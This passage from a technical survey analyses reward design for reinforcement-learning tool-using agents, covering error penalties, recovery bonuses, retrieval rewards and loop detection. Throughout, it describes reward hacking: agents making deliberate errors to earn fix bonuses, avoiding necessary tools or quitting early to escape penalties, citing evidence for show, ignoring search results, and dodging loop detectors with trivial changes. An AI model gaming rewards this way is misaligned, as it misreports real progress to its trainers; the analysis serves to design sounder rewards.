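A single bad turn can trigger several penalties. The search agent in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning, has separate penalties for malformed calls, the number of calls and repeated searches. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026), which trains software-repair agents, limits the combined penalty. It penalises a tool error by 0.5 and a very long response by up to another 0.5, but clips their sum to 0.25 per turn. A turn with a tool error is therefore penalised by 0.25, whether or not the response is also very long.

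The Laguna report uses a much smaller penalty of 0.05 and applies it only to the tokens of the step that failed. It lists a penalty of 0.1 for malformed calls, but a malformed call also forfeits the 1 point for completing the task, because the reward comes from the first check that a rollout fails. A malformed call therefore lowers the reward by 1.1 if the rollout would otherwise have succeeded, and by 0.1 if it would have failed anyway.

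### Training the agent to recover

A penalty makes the failed call less likely, but it doesn't show the agent what to do next. In *Failure makes the agent stronger*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) train the agent directly on how to recover. They take a correct sequence of calls and break one of them by calling a tool out of order, repeating a call, substituting the wrong tool or corrupting the arguments. A language model writes an error message that the tool might return. The agent sees the broken call and the message, writes a short diagnosis (a "reflection"), and then makes a corrected call.

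The reward compares the agent's output with a reference. It combines the similarity of the diagnosis, an all-or-nothing match on the corrected calls and the similarity of any final message, then reduces the total if parts are missing or the number of calls is wrong. When the result is close to zero, the agent gets a smaller reward for overall text similarity, so that early attempts still provide some training signal. The training set has about 5,000 examples, and two annotators spent 18 days editing the reference diagnoses.

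Su and colleagues tested repair on about 1,000 further examples with planted errors. The table shows how often (in percent) an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced at least one successful repair.

| Training | One try | Three tries | Five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| None, with a prompt for self-correction | 1.5 | 9.3 | 12.6 |
| Imitation of the reference repairs | 3.2 | 12.4 | 16.9 |
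| Reinforcement learning | 4.7 | 20.5 | 26.4 |

Reinforcement learning clearly beats imitation here, although the trained model still fails on more than 95% of first tries. Two Qwen models also improved their first-try success rates, one from 2.4% to 9.3% and the other from 9.6% to 14.9%.

The planted errors in the test come from the same four categories as those in training, so BFCL V3 is a better check of whether the skill transfers to other tasks. Multi-turn accuracy there rose from 5.1% to 7.1% for the Llama model, and from 11.0% to 14.9% and 16.3% to 20.8% for the two Qwen models. These gains are modest. Fang and colleagues' baseline without generated tasks raised the same Llama model from 5.5% to 28.3%, but it trained on half of BFCL's multi-turn tasks and its test tasks came from the other half.

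Planted errors may also differ from a model's own mistakes, which change as it learns. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the model's own failures. When a call fails during training, a second model, trained to simulate error messages, writes diagnostic feedback. The failed attempt and the feedback become the starting point of a new training example, from which the current model makes several attempts to recover.

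With this method, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 46.75% on the multi-turn part of BFCL V4, a later version of the benchmark, compared with 42.75% with ordinary GRPO. Zhang and colleagues also report that its error recovery rate rose by 5.7 percentage points. Some of the overall gain could come from extra practice on difficult tasks, since every failure leads to more attempts.

### When a deliberate error pays

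A designer could also encourage recovery with a bonus inside an ordinary rollout. Let $v$ be the normal bonus for a call that runs, $e$ the penalty for an error, and $b$ the extra bonus for fixing one. The agent can get the call right the first time, or make an error and then correct it:

$$\text{clean call: } v \qquad\qquad \text{error and fix: } -e + v + b$$

If the recovery bonus is $b$ and the error penalty is $e$, making an error and then correcting it earns $b - e$ more than making the correct call straight away, so a deliberate error increases the total reward whenever $b$ exceeds $e$. For example, with a penalty of 0.05 and a bonus of 0.1, searching from "NYC" and then from "JFK" earns 0.05 more than searching from "JFK" straight away.

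With an outcome reward of 1, a margin of 0.05 for making and fixing an error has little effect while many rollouts still fail, but it can have a large effect once they all succeed. Suppose two rollouts in a group of four complete the booking, one cleanly for a score of 1 and one with an error and a fix for 1.05, while the other two score 0. The successful rollouts get advantages of +0.95 and +1.05, so training reinforces both about equally. Once the model has learned the task, all four may succeed, three cleanly and one after fixing an error. The clean rollouts then get −0.58 and the other gets +1.73, so training suppresses the clean solution.

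A deliberate error also increases the agent's average reward only if the agent can reliably fix it. If it repairs only 90% of its errors and otherwise fails the task, a deliberate error yields an average reward of −0.05 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.94, less than the 1 for a clean success. The agent therefore benefits only from trivial errors, such as entering a wrong airport code that it already knows how to correct.

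A recovery bonus $b$ no larger than the error penalty $e$ removes the incentive to make errors on purpose and then fix them. When $b = e$, an error and its fix together earn the same reward as a clean call, before discounting. Even with no recovery bonus, the agent still has a reason to repair real mistakes, because after the penalty a fix earns the normal bonus and keeps the outcome reward within reach. Agents trained with chemistry tools have learned to repair their own calls without a recovery bonus.

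The placement of the bonus also affects whether the original error is rewarded. *DeepSeekMath*'s turn-level method credits each step with the rewards that follow it, so a bonus for the fix also raises the advantage of the error that made the fix possible. If the designer applies the bonus only to the tokens of the corrected call, as the Laguna report does with its error penalty, the error gets none of it. Su and colleagues avoid the problem because their examples start after a broken call that someone else wrote, so the model gets credit only for the repair. The recovery attempts in Fission-GRPO also start after the failure.

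Schemes without a recovery bonus can accidentally reward errors. Zhu and colleagues give 0.3 for each distinct call after the first, and a failed search and its correction count as two distinct calls. On a task with two reference calls, a solution with no errors scores 2.5 for matching plus 0.3, or 2.8. One extra failed search adds another 0.3 but cuts the matching score to two thirds of 2.5, so the total falls to about 2.27. Without the matching score, the solution with the failed search would score higher.

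### When avoiding tools pays

Penalties can also make an agent too cautious. Suppose a call fails with probability $f$, costs $e$ when it fails, and raises the chance of completing the task by $\Delta$. With an outcome reward of 1 and no bonus for calls that run, the call is worth making only if

$$\Delta > f e$$

For an agent that usually succeeds, a necessary call easily passes this test. If leaving it out lowers the chance of success from 80% to zero, $\Delta$ is 0.8, far above any reasonable penalty. But on a task that the agent completes only 2% of the time, a necessary call has a $\Delta$ of just 0.02. With a penalty of 0.05, the agent earns more reward on average by skipping any such call that fails more than 40% of the time. The penalty therefore discourages risky calls most on the tasks the agent rarely completes, where it has the most to learn.

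The problem is worse in groups where every rollout fails. Suppose three rollouts each make one failed call and then stop, while the fourth stops without making any calls. Their scores are −0.05, −0.05, −0.05 and 0, so the fourth rollout gets an advantage of +1.73. A smaller penalty would produce the same advantage, as with the bonus for B.

*TreeFlex* (2026), which trains agents for web research and software repair, penalises errors only in successful rollouts. If every rollout in a group fails, they all score zero, so giving up early earns no advantage. Within a successful rollout, the penalty for a failed action applies only to that action. However, a model with few successes gets almost no feedback about its errors.

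The Laguna report subtracts 0.1 if the agent exits before making a minimum number of calls. This discourages the agent from giving up immediately, but it can avoid the penalty by making a few harmless lookups. Su and colleagues penalise a missing call directly when the reference contains one, which is more precise but requires a reference.

The clearest measured case of tool avoidance here comes from Kulkarni and colleagues, whose reward for calls that run led their model to fall back on a few "safe" tools. Missing the bonus steered the model away from tools that might fail, as a penalty would. Abdelaziz and colleagues penalised extra calls from the first one onwards, which may have made their agent too cautious in a similar way, since it did slightly worse on BFCL than it did without a penalty.

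Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that penalties don't always make an agent avoid tools. One of their measures compares the agent's calls with the reference at every turn, so skipping a necessary call lowers it. The combined score that includes this measure was higher with the full reward than with the format penalty alone (36.5 against 35.1 on familiar tools, and 36.3 against 33.7 on new ones). But their agent also earned substantial rewards for making the right calls, which may have offset any pressure to make fewer. A cleaner test would change only the size of the error penalty and record how often the agent attempts calls that are necessary but likely to fail.

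## How can a reward tell that a retrieval was useful?

Error penalties teach a search agent little, because a search call almost never fails. Its only argument is usually a text query, and a search engine returns something for nearly any query. A bonus for calls that run therefore rewards a pointless search as much as a useful one. To tell the two apart, designers have to look at the returned text. They mainly check whether it contains the known answer, resembles reference documents, or raises the model's probability of the correct answer.

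An agent that doesn't know the answer to "In which city was the author of *Frankenstein* born?" can search for the novel, learn that Mary Shelley wrote it, then search for her and find that she was born in London.

### Looking for the answer in the results

The simplest check is whether the correct answer appears in the text of the retrieved passages. This requires only questions with known answers, which an outcome reward already needs. *TSPO* (2026) uses this check to find partial progress in failed rollouts, and assigns turn-level rewards according to the first turn whose results contain the answer.

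This check makes errors in both directions. A page about *Frankenstein* may mention that a London publisher first printed it, so the first search would earn the reward for the wrong reason. If the page doesn't mention London, the search earns nothing, although the agent needed it to identify the author. An agent can also earn the reward by putting a guess in the query, since searching for "Mary Shelley London" will probably return text containing "London" whether or not she was born there.

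Wei and colleagues used this check in the two-turn trivia task described earlier. The first turn earns 0.2 if the search runs and another 0.5 if an accepted answer appears in the results. The final response earns 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for containing an accepted answer, and up to 0.2 for each of two format checks.

They call their turn-level method multi-turn GRPO (MT-GRPO). If $A^I$ is the advantage from the search rewards and $A^O$ the one from the outcome rewards, the two turns get

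$$A_{\text{search}} = A^I + \alpha A^O, \qquad A_{\text{answer}} = A^O$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, discounts the later reward. The table compares this with adding all the rewards into one score, for a group of four rollouts. To keep the numbers simple, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\alpha$ is 1.

| Answer in results | Final answer | One score: both turns | MT-GRPO: search | MT-GRPO: answer |
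|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct | +1.34 | +2 | +1 |
| Yes | Wrong | −0.45 | 0 | −1 |
| No | Correct | +0.45 | 0 | +1 |
| No | Wrong | −1.34 | −2 | −1 |

In the second rollout, the search found the answer but the agent then got it wrong, so the single score discourages the search. MT-GRPO discourages only the final turn and neither reinforces nor discourages the search. In the third rollout, the single score reinforces a search that found nothing.

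The next table repeats the earlier results and adds how often the search found the answer, all in percent. Each trained version started from the same Qwen2.5 base model and had 300 training steps with 21 rollouts per question.

| Model | Search ran | Answer in results | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, untrained | 28.0 | 18.7 | 4.7 |
| Instruction-tuned model, no further training | 81.3 | 56.3 | 15.6 |
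| Outcome reward only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All rewards in one score | 100 | 74.5 | 33.5 |
| MT-GRPO | 100 | 78.5 | 50.1 |

The outcome-only run collapsed, so the run trained on the combined score is the better baseline. MT-GRPO beat it by 16.6 points on exact match but by only 4 points on how often the search results contained the answer, so most of the gain came from what the agent did with the results. The baseline agent had the answer in its search results on three quarters of the questions but gave an exact match on only a third. No run removed only the 0.5 reward for finding the answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much that reward contributed.

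For longer tasks, Wei and colleagues switched to PPO, which avoids MT-GRPO's branching, and had a 120-billion-parameter language model judge each turn. The judge has the correct answer and gives 0.3 for information that helps reach it, which could include the name Mary Shelley. A correctly formatted turn earns 0.1 and a badly formatted one loses 0.2. Each turn loses another 0.1 for every search so far, including the current one, so a useful, correctly formatted first search earns 0.3 in total and a fourth earns nothing.

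Across seven question sets, this agent averaged 44.7% exact matches, compared with 43.2% for an agent trained with PPO and an outcome reward alone. The share of correctly formatted outputs rose from 89.5% to 99.9%, which may explain part of this small gain.

Turn-level rewards can also lower performance. Wei and colleagues split each rollout into one training example per turn, each with its own reward. The average score fell to 29.3%, and agents trained on split rollouts often earned high step rewards but low outcome rewards. The same split with only an outcome reward scored 33.5%, so the split caused much of the drop. On airline tasks, naive turn-level rewards have made agents worse even without such a split.

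### The retrieval reward in the Search-R1 study

Search-R1 is a widely used method for training search agents with a reward only for the correct answer. Several of its developers later tested whether extra rewards would help. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, added a format reward $\lambda_f$ and then a retrieval reward $\lambda_r$:

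| Final answer | Format | Answer in results | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Valid | Either | 1 |
| Correct | Invalid | Either | $1-\lambda_f$ |
| Wrong | Valid | Yes | $\lambda_f+\lambda_r$ |
| Wrong | Valid | No | $\lambda_f$ |
| Wrong | Invalid | Either | 0 |

The format reward was 0.2 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.4 for the 7-billion-parameter one, and the retrieval reward was 0.1 for both. The next table gives average exact-match accuracy (in percent) on the same seven question sets when training starts from base models.

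| Model and algorithm | Outcome only | With format | With format and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 30.3 | 38.9 | 34.0 |
| 3B, GRPO | 31.2 | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| 7B, PPO | 43.1 | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| 7B, GRPO | 35.0 | 42.0 | 41.0 |

The format reward helped in all four cases, by 7 points or more in three of them. But it lowered accuracy in four of the twelve comparisons that Jin and colleagues made in total, which also covered 14-billion-parameter and instruction-tuned models. Three of those four drops were with instruction-tuned models.

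With the retrieval reward, accuracy fell in three of the four cases and barely rose in the other. Increasing $\lambda_r$ made the 7-billion-parameter PPO agent even worse. Jin and colleagues suggest that the outcome reward already teaches the agent to search well, because it answers correctly more often when it finds the right text. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When the search engine returned random passages during training, the agent quickly learned to stop searching.

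Their design gives the retrieval reward only when the final answer is wrong, and folds it into one score for the whole rollout. This narrows the reward gap between right and wrong answers and can't separate a good search from a bad one within a rollout. The result is good evidence against this particular bonus, but a reward placed at the search turn could still do better. The 1.5-point gain with Wei and colleagues' judge suggests the benefit over a stable outcome-only run would be modest.

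### Comparing results with reference documents

With a list of the documents that a question requires, a reward can credit the first *Frankenstein* search without waiting for "London" to appear. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, measure how closely each search result resembles each reference document. They use cosine similarity between TF-IDF vectors, a measure of word overlap that gives more weight to rare words. For each reference document, the software stores the best similarity so far, and the agent earns reward only for improving on it:

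$$G^t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(c_i^t - m_i,\, 0)$$

Here $n$ is the number of reference documents, $c_i^t$ is the best match to document $i$ in search $t$, and $m_i$ is the best match from earlier searches. The step reward is $G^t - P^t$, where $P^t$ is the share of this search's results that the agent had already retrieved.

Suppose the reference documents are a page about the novel and a page about Shelley. The first search matches them at 0.8 and 0.1, which gives a gain of 0.45. Repeating that search adds no gain and incurs a penalty of 1. A search for Shelley that raises the second match to 0.9 adds a gain of 0.4. The total gain over a rollout can't exceed 1, so extra searches can't keep increasing it.

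The penalty has no such limit and can outweigh real progress. If the Shelley search returns three documents and two are repeats, the penalty is 0.67, so the search scores −0.27 even though it found the missing page.

$G^t$, which Wang and colleagues call information gain, measures resemblance to chosen documents rather than what the model has learned. Another page that gives Shelley's birthplace in different words could score close to zero. The method also rewards queries for resembling reference queries, which the researchers generated with GPT-4o.

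They trained on about 19,000 questions and tested on four sets of questions that need several facts. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the full reward averaged 36.2% exact matches, compared with 32.2% for PPO with a reward for the final answer only. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the averages were 29.4% and about 18%.

For the smaller model, adding $G^t$ alone raised accuracy to 29.8%, which was almost the whole improvement. But when Wang and colleagues removed only the repetition penalty from the 7-billion-parameter model's reward, accuracy fell to 31.5%, slightly below the answer-only baseline. For the larger model, rewarding useful documents and queries helped only when the reward also penalized repeated results.

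Wei and colleagues later tested the published 7-billion-parameter *StepSearch* model on their seven sets of questions. It scored 37.3%, below the 43.2% for Search-R1 trained with only an outcome reward. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because Search-R1 trained on about 170,000 questions, nine times as many as *StepSearch*. Only 55.5% of the *StepSearch* model's outputs passed Wei and colleagues' format check.

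### Measuring the change in the answer's probability

A reward can also measure how much a search helps the model itself. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, take this approach, and *A$^2$TGPO* (2026) builds on it. After each turn, the training software computes the probability that the model would give the correct answer at that point. The turn's reward is the change:

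$$g_t = p(a \mid q, h_t) - p(a \mid q, h_{t-1})$$

where $q$ is the question, $a$ is the correct answer and $h_t$ is the conversation up to turn $t$. The calculation adjusts for the length of the answer, so that long answers don't automatically look improbable. The final turn gets the outcome reward instead. This requires one extra pass over the answer per turn but no reference documents.

Suppose the model gives "London" a probability of 0.3 before searching, 0.6 after one search identifies the author as Mary Shelley, and 0.95 after a second search returns information about her. The searches earn 0.3 and 0.35, the increases in probability. A model that started at 0.95 would earn almost nothing for either search, because its probability for the answer was already high.

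Misleading text can also make the reward negative. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026), which uses a related measure based on the model's uncertainty, gives an example in which a search for a magazine returned information about a song and the turn scored −0.915. In another example, a good search received a positive reward even though the agent then reasoned badly and answered incorrectly.

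How a reward measures the change in probability affects which searches earn most. *CIGPO* (2026) uses the change in the logarithm of the probability, so a rise from 1% to 10% earns 2.3 and a rise from 50% to 95% earns 0.64. Using the difference in probability would reverse this order, with rewards of 0.09 and 0.45. *CIGPO* also takes the probabilities from a frozen copy of the model. If they came from the model being trained, the same search could earn a different reward after each update.

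*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) sets negative changes in probability to zero, so that a temporary loss of confidence is not penalized. However, this lets the agent be rewarded more than once for the same gain. If the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, falls back to 0.5 and returns to 0.9, the agent receives a total reward of 0.8 for a net gain of 0.4.

A higher probability doesn't prove that the text supports the answer, either. A passage that repeats "London" for an unrelated reason may make the model more likely to answer "London". *Dr. Free* (2026) applies information gain to whole questions and checks for a similar shortcut. It compares the answer's likelihood with and without the retrieved evidence. For questions meant to need several passages, it also tests whether any single passage is enough.

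Agents that question users can also exploit information rewards by asking generic questions. *InfoPO* (2026) rewards an agent for messages whose replies change what the agent is likely to do next. A question such as "Could you tell me more?" might draw a long reply that changes the agent's behaviour without supplying the missing detail. To check for this, *InfoPO* compares generic questions with requests for specific details, such as an order number, controlling for reply length.

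### Searching without using the results

An agent can retrieve the right page and still answer from memory. Suppose it already knows that Shelley was born in London but makes two searches anyway and ignores the results. The calls are valid and the answer is correct, so it earns full format and outcome rewards. But an agent that ignores results will answer incorrectly when its memory is wrong, even if the correct information is on the page.

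*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines tool-call hacking as an agent earning high reward by meeting format requirements and answering correctly, while its reasoning and actions don't causally depend on what the tools returned. The paper limits the definition to retrieval tools because errors in code or calculations are usually easier to see.

Ma and colleagues look for two signs of reward hacking. One is overuse of a single tool. They retrained an earlier agent, DeepResearcher, with format and answer rewards and a larger set of tools. The retrained agent made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the tool that opens pages. This is weak evidence of hacking, because an agent can rely on one tool and still read what it returns.

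The other, more direct sign is that the reasoning and the answer should change when someone changes the retrieved text in a way that matters. In one demonstration, Ma and colleagues replaced a tool's entire response with the word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on, while their own agent marked the response as unhelpful and tried another tool. Ma and colleagues report that this contrast holds across questions, but they show only one example and give no failure rate for either agent.

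Their training method makes the agent declare, after each tool response, whether the response was helpful and which retrieved items it is using. The reward for a complete rollout is

$$R = \frac{R_{\text{cite}} + R_{\text{evidence}} + R_{\text{answer}}}{3}$$

and a rollout with invalid overall format gets −1 instead. $R_{\text{cite}}$ gives +1 for each declaration that meets three conditions and −1 otherwise, averaged over the steps. The declaration must parse, the cited items must exist, and the agent must cite something if it says "yes" and nothing if it says "no".

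$R_{\text{evidence}}$ tests whether the verdict depends on the retrieved text. At one randomly chosen step with a valid citation, the software changes that text and measures the probability of "yes" again. If the agent had said "yes", the software replaces the cited passages with unrelated ones and rewards the fall in probability, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a reward of 0.7. If the agent had said "no", the software inserts a passage that a language model has written to look relevant, and rewards a rise in probability.

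$R_{\text{answer}}$ combines two scores from judge models, one for how well the cited evidence supports the final answer and one for whether the answer is correct. Training starts with more weight on support and shifts towards correctness as the agent improves.

The table averages results over seven question sets. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer, and the last column is a language model's assessment of correctness.

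| Agent | F1 | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher, original tools | 53.9 | 61.8 |
| DeepResearcher, larger set of tools | 52.6 | 60.2 |
| Proof-of-Use, imitation only | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Proof-of-Use, full training | 57.2 | 67.4 |

The full method beat DeepResearcher with the larger set of tools by 7.2 points on the judge's score and 4.6 on F1. The F1 gap is probably the safer estimate, since Proof-of-Use trained its agent on a judge's scores. The agent also began by imitating rollouts from GPT-5, which gave poor results alone but may have made the later training more effective.

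Ma and colleagues also tested the agents on biomedical questions with an irrelevant tool added. On one of the two question sets, the extra tool lowered DeepResearcher's score from 38.9 to 31.8, while the Proof-of-Use agent's fell only from 45.6 to 43.9. This fits the claim that their agent relies more on what tools return, though better tool selection would also explain it.

### Can an agent cite for show?

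An agent can earn the full citation reward without using any evidence. It can cite any item from the list after each "yes", because the reward doesn't check whether the cited passage contains anything relevant. It can also answer "no" every time and cite nothing.

The evidence test is harder to game, but it measures only the probability of the word "yes". A model could learn to judge correctly whether a passage is on topic and still answer from memory. It would then pass the test even though the passage had no effect on its answer. The test for "no" verdicts also rewards the agent for trusting a passage that looks relevant, even if the passage is false.

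Scoring the answer against the cited evidence is a better test of whether a retrieval was useful. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, training often collapsed without this part of the reward. But evidence can support an answer even if the agent didn't rely on it. An agent that already remembers that Mary Shelley was born in London can search for her, cite a page that gives her birthplace and receive the full score, although it would have given the same answer without the page.

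Another problem is that the weights favour tool use even where the agent doesn't need it. An agent that answers correctly without calling a tool earns at most 0.33, since it has nothing to cite and no step to test. One that searches, cites properly and scores 0.7 on the evidence test earns at least 0.57, even if its answer is wrong.

*Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) rewards each turn that follows a retrieval according to how much the turn depends on the retrieved evidence, without relying on citations. It normalises these rewards separately from the outcome reward so that neither dominates because of its scale.

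The most direct way to test whether an agent depends on its search results would be to change a fact in them and check the final answer. If every retrieved page gave Shelley's birthplace as Bristol, an agent that relied on the pages would answer "Bristol". However, an agent that read them and rightly distrusted them would answer "London", as would one that never read them. Questions about invented people would avoid this ambiguity, because the model has no memorized answers to them. But they would show only that the agent can use its search results when it has to. It might still ignore them when it has a memorized answer.

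## How are loops detected and penalised, and does it help?

Zhu and colleagues' schedule penalises rollout A heavily for repeating its flight search in call 5. But calling the same tool again is sometimes right, for example to check whether a job has finished. A loop penalty therefore needs a detector that separates wasted repeats from useful ones.

### Ways to detect repetition

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, count a call as looping if the agent made the same call earlier in the rollout and got the same observation. Each turn $t$ has a signature

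$$x_t = (\kappa(a_t),\, o_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the call, $o_t$ is the observation, and $\kappa$ removes differences in spacing and argument order. The turn is a loop if $x_t = x_i$ for some earlier turn $i$. The observations must match exactly. The earlier call can be anywhere in the rollout, so A's call 5 would still count if the agent had looked up the customer in between.

In one of their examples, an agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searches three times for the next unvisited server and gets the same location each time, because it hasn't called the tool that marks the server as visited.

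A duplicate-observation rule penalises any turn whose observation has already appeared, regardless of which call produced it. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds such a penalty to the task reward.

Another approach is to count how often the agent takes each action in each state. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, describe the state by selected facts, such as the agent's location, what it is carrying and which actions are available. Their detector triggers when the agent proposes an action that it has already executed twice in the same state. They use the detector to decide when to call a stronger model, but a designer could instead penalise the agent when the detector triggers.

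Some penalties target repeated text rather than repeated tool calls. *Perceive, Interact, Reason* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent with image tools and penalises repeated characters, words, sentences and long passages in its output. This discourages degenerate text, but an agent can still repeat a short call many times while wording its reasoning differently each time. Chen and colleagues tried a related penalty that makes recently used tokens less likely during generation, and the share of rollouts with a loop rose from 57.3% to 65.7%.

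### Hard cases for each detector

The table applies three of these rules to cases where repetition may be useful or hard to detect. For the last column, we assume the penalty starts the third time the agent takes an action in the same state.

| Case | Same call and observation | Same observation | Third time in the same state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling a job: "running", "running", "done" | Penalty for the second "running" | Penalty for the second "running" | Penalty for the poll that returns "done" |
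| Retry after a timeout, which works | None | None | None |
| Retry after a timeout, which times out again | Penalty | Penalty | None until the third attempt |
| Rerunning a test that still fails after an edit | Penalty | Penalty | None if the state includes the code |
| Alternating between two lookups | Penalty from the third call | Penalty from the third call | Penalty from the fifth call |
| Same search with the result limit changed from 20 to 21 | None | Penalty if the list is the same | None |
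| Two different updates that both return "OK" | None | Penalty for the second | None |

An agent that polls a job learns from each "running" reply that the job hasn't finished. A penalty might usefully make the agent wait longer between checks, but could also make the agent stop checking. If the status message includes the time, every observation is different, so exact-match rules miss even constant polling. A designer could exempt status checks or provide a tool that waits until the job ends.

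Penalising the repeated test is probably the worst mistake in the table, because the unchanged failure shows that the edit didn't work. Adding a code version number to the signature can fix this, so that a repeat counts only if the code hasn't changed since the earlier run. But the agent could then escape the penalty by adding a blank line before each run. An exact match on the output would also miss real loops when test reports include the running time, as they often do.

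Rules that compare only neighbouring calls, such as Zhu and colleagues' penalty for making the same call twice in a row, miss the alternating lookups. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, has a similar weakness because its detector, as Chen and colleagues describe it, requires the same action and observation four times in a row.

Changing a search limit from 20 to 21 creates a new call, so only the duplicate-observation rule catches the repetition. Dupty and colleagues argue that an agent can avoid their penalty only by reaching a different state, because the agent controls its actions but not the text that comes back. This is plausible for a game with fixed messages, but an agent with a code interpreter can print a different number each time and get a new observation without making progress.

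In rollouts from Chen and colleagues' untrained agent, 29.9% of repeated calls returned something new, so a rule that penalised repeats without checking the observations would wrongly penalise almost a third of them. Also, 22.5% of actions returned an observation that a different action had already produced. A penalty for duplicate observations would apply to these actions, although they don't seem to indicate trouble. When the agent kept its full history, the odds of failure were about 31% lower on tasks that contained them.

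Looser matching could catch more evasions but would also flag more useful calls. When Chen and colleagues treated observations as identical if they were at least 90% similar, their trained agent looped in 3.0% of rollouts instead of 6.1%, but its success rate was 20.0% instead of 25.9%.

### Training an agent on its own loops

CodeGym turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls, such as the server grid above. Chen and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 300 of these tasks, with a limit of 30 turns each. Whenever the history exceeded 4,096 tokens, the model summarised its older turns and continued from the summary.

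This compression makes loops much more common. The agent looped in 57.3% of rollouts with summaries and 29.0% with its full history. In a separate test, the agent repeated its latest completed call 3.3% of the time when the call's record was present and 48.8% when Chen and colleagues deleted it. Missing records don't explain every loop, because a quarter of the compressed rollouts repeated a call that still appeared word for word in the context.

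Chen and colleagues tried two main ways to train the agent out of looping. One was GRPO with a penalty for each looping call. The other, DeLoop, trains on pairs of calls from the agent's own rollouts. For each looping call, it finds the first later call in the same rollout that is different and isn't itself a loop. In the server example, this is the call that marks the server as visited. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to favour the later call over the looping one:

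$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the history before the loop, $y^+$ is the later call and $y^-$ is the looping call. $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original model, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant (0.05 here). The loss falls as $\pi$ makes $y^+$ more likely relative to $y^-$ than the original model did. The method needs no reference answers or task rewards, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs came from failed rollouts.

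DeLoop-Mix adds 4,635 pairs from household and computer-terminal tasks. The table shows the results on CodeGym.

| Agent | Rollouts with a loop (%) | Success (%) | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, untrained | 29.0 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| Summaries, untrained | 57.3 | 25.1 | 15.0 |
| GRPO, one loop reward per rollout | 47.3 | 25.3 | 13.5 |
| GRPO, penalty for each looping call | 15.0 | 24.7 | 6.4 |
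| DeLoop | 6.1 | 25.9 | 4.7 |
| DeLoop-Mix | 10.1 | 30.3 | 5.9 |

The GRPO penalty and DeLoop both removed most loops and more than halved the number of steps, but neither clearly changed the success rate. With 300 tasks, chance can easily move a 25% success rate by two or three points, and each GRPO result comes from a single run.

Penalising the looping call itself mattered, since a single loop reward for the whole rollout left almost half of the rollouts looping. DeLoop pairs each looping call with a later call, and both helped reduce looping. The agent still looped in 37.7% of rollouts when it only imitated the later calls, and in 41.9% when training paired each looping call with a random earlier action instead.

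### Fewer loops through less activity

An agent can avoid loops by answering immediately. Neither the GRPO penalty nor DeLoop included a reward for completing the task, so nothing in the training directly discouraged the agent from stopping too soon.

At 250 points where an agent had looped, Chen and colleagues recorded what each version did next. The figures are percentages. The remaining outputs were other calls or text the software couldn't parse.

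| Next action | Untrained | GRPO penalty | DeLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The looping call | 15.6 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| The call that had later broken the loop | 20.8 | 18.8 | 19.2 |
| Submit an answer | 3.6 | 26.0 | 24.0 |

Training made the agent submit an answer much more often, in place of both looping calls and some that weren't loops. It didn't make the agent more likely to choose the call that had broken the loop.

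With a higher learning rate, DeLoop cut the loop rate further, to 0.7%, but the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and its success rate fell to 19.3%. A loop rate therefore means little without the success rate and the number of steps per task.

Shorter rollouts don't explain the whole reduction, however. In steps 5 to 9 of the rollouts that got that far, the share of looping calls fell from 22.3% to 4.1%. Stopping early was often harmless. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the DeLoop agent answered within four steps on average. It solved 30.1% of its attempts at these tasks in 2.7 steps, while the untrained agent solved the same share in 13.0 steps.

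Useful repeats also fell, from 10.6% to 5.8% of steps. Because the agent also took far fewer steps, the total number of useful repeats fell by about 83%. Chen and colleagues also looked at points where an earlier repeat had returned something new, so trying again was reasonable. The untrained agent tried again 51.7% of the time and the DeLoop agent 36.1%. This could be a problem in an environment where the agent has to wait for jobs or retry unreliable services.

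Adding an outcome reward would give the agent an incentive to keep going, but as with error penalties, that incentive is weakest on tasks it rarely completes.

### Do loops cause failure?

In all six models that Chen and colleagues compared, rollouts with loops failed more often than those without. The average failure rates were 59.5% with loops and 33.4% without, and for Qwen3-8B they were 84.9% and 67.7%. Loops can cause failure by using up turns. But a hard task can also lead to both a loop and a failure, since it takes more turns and gives the agent more chances to get stuck.

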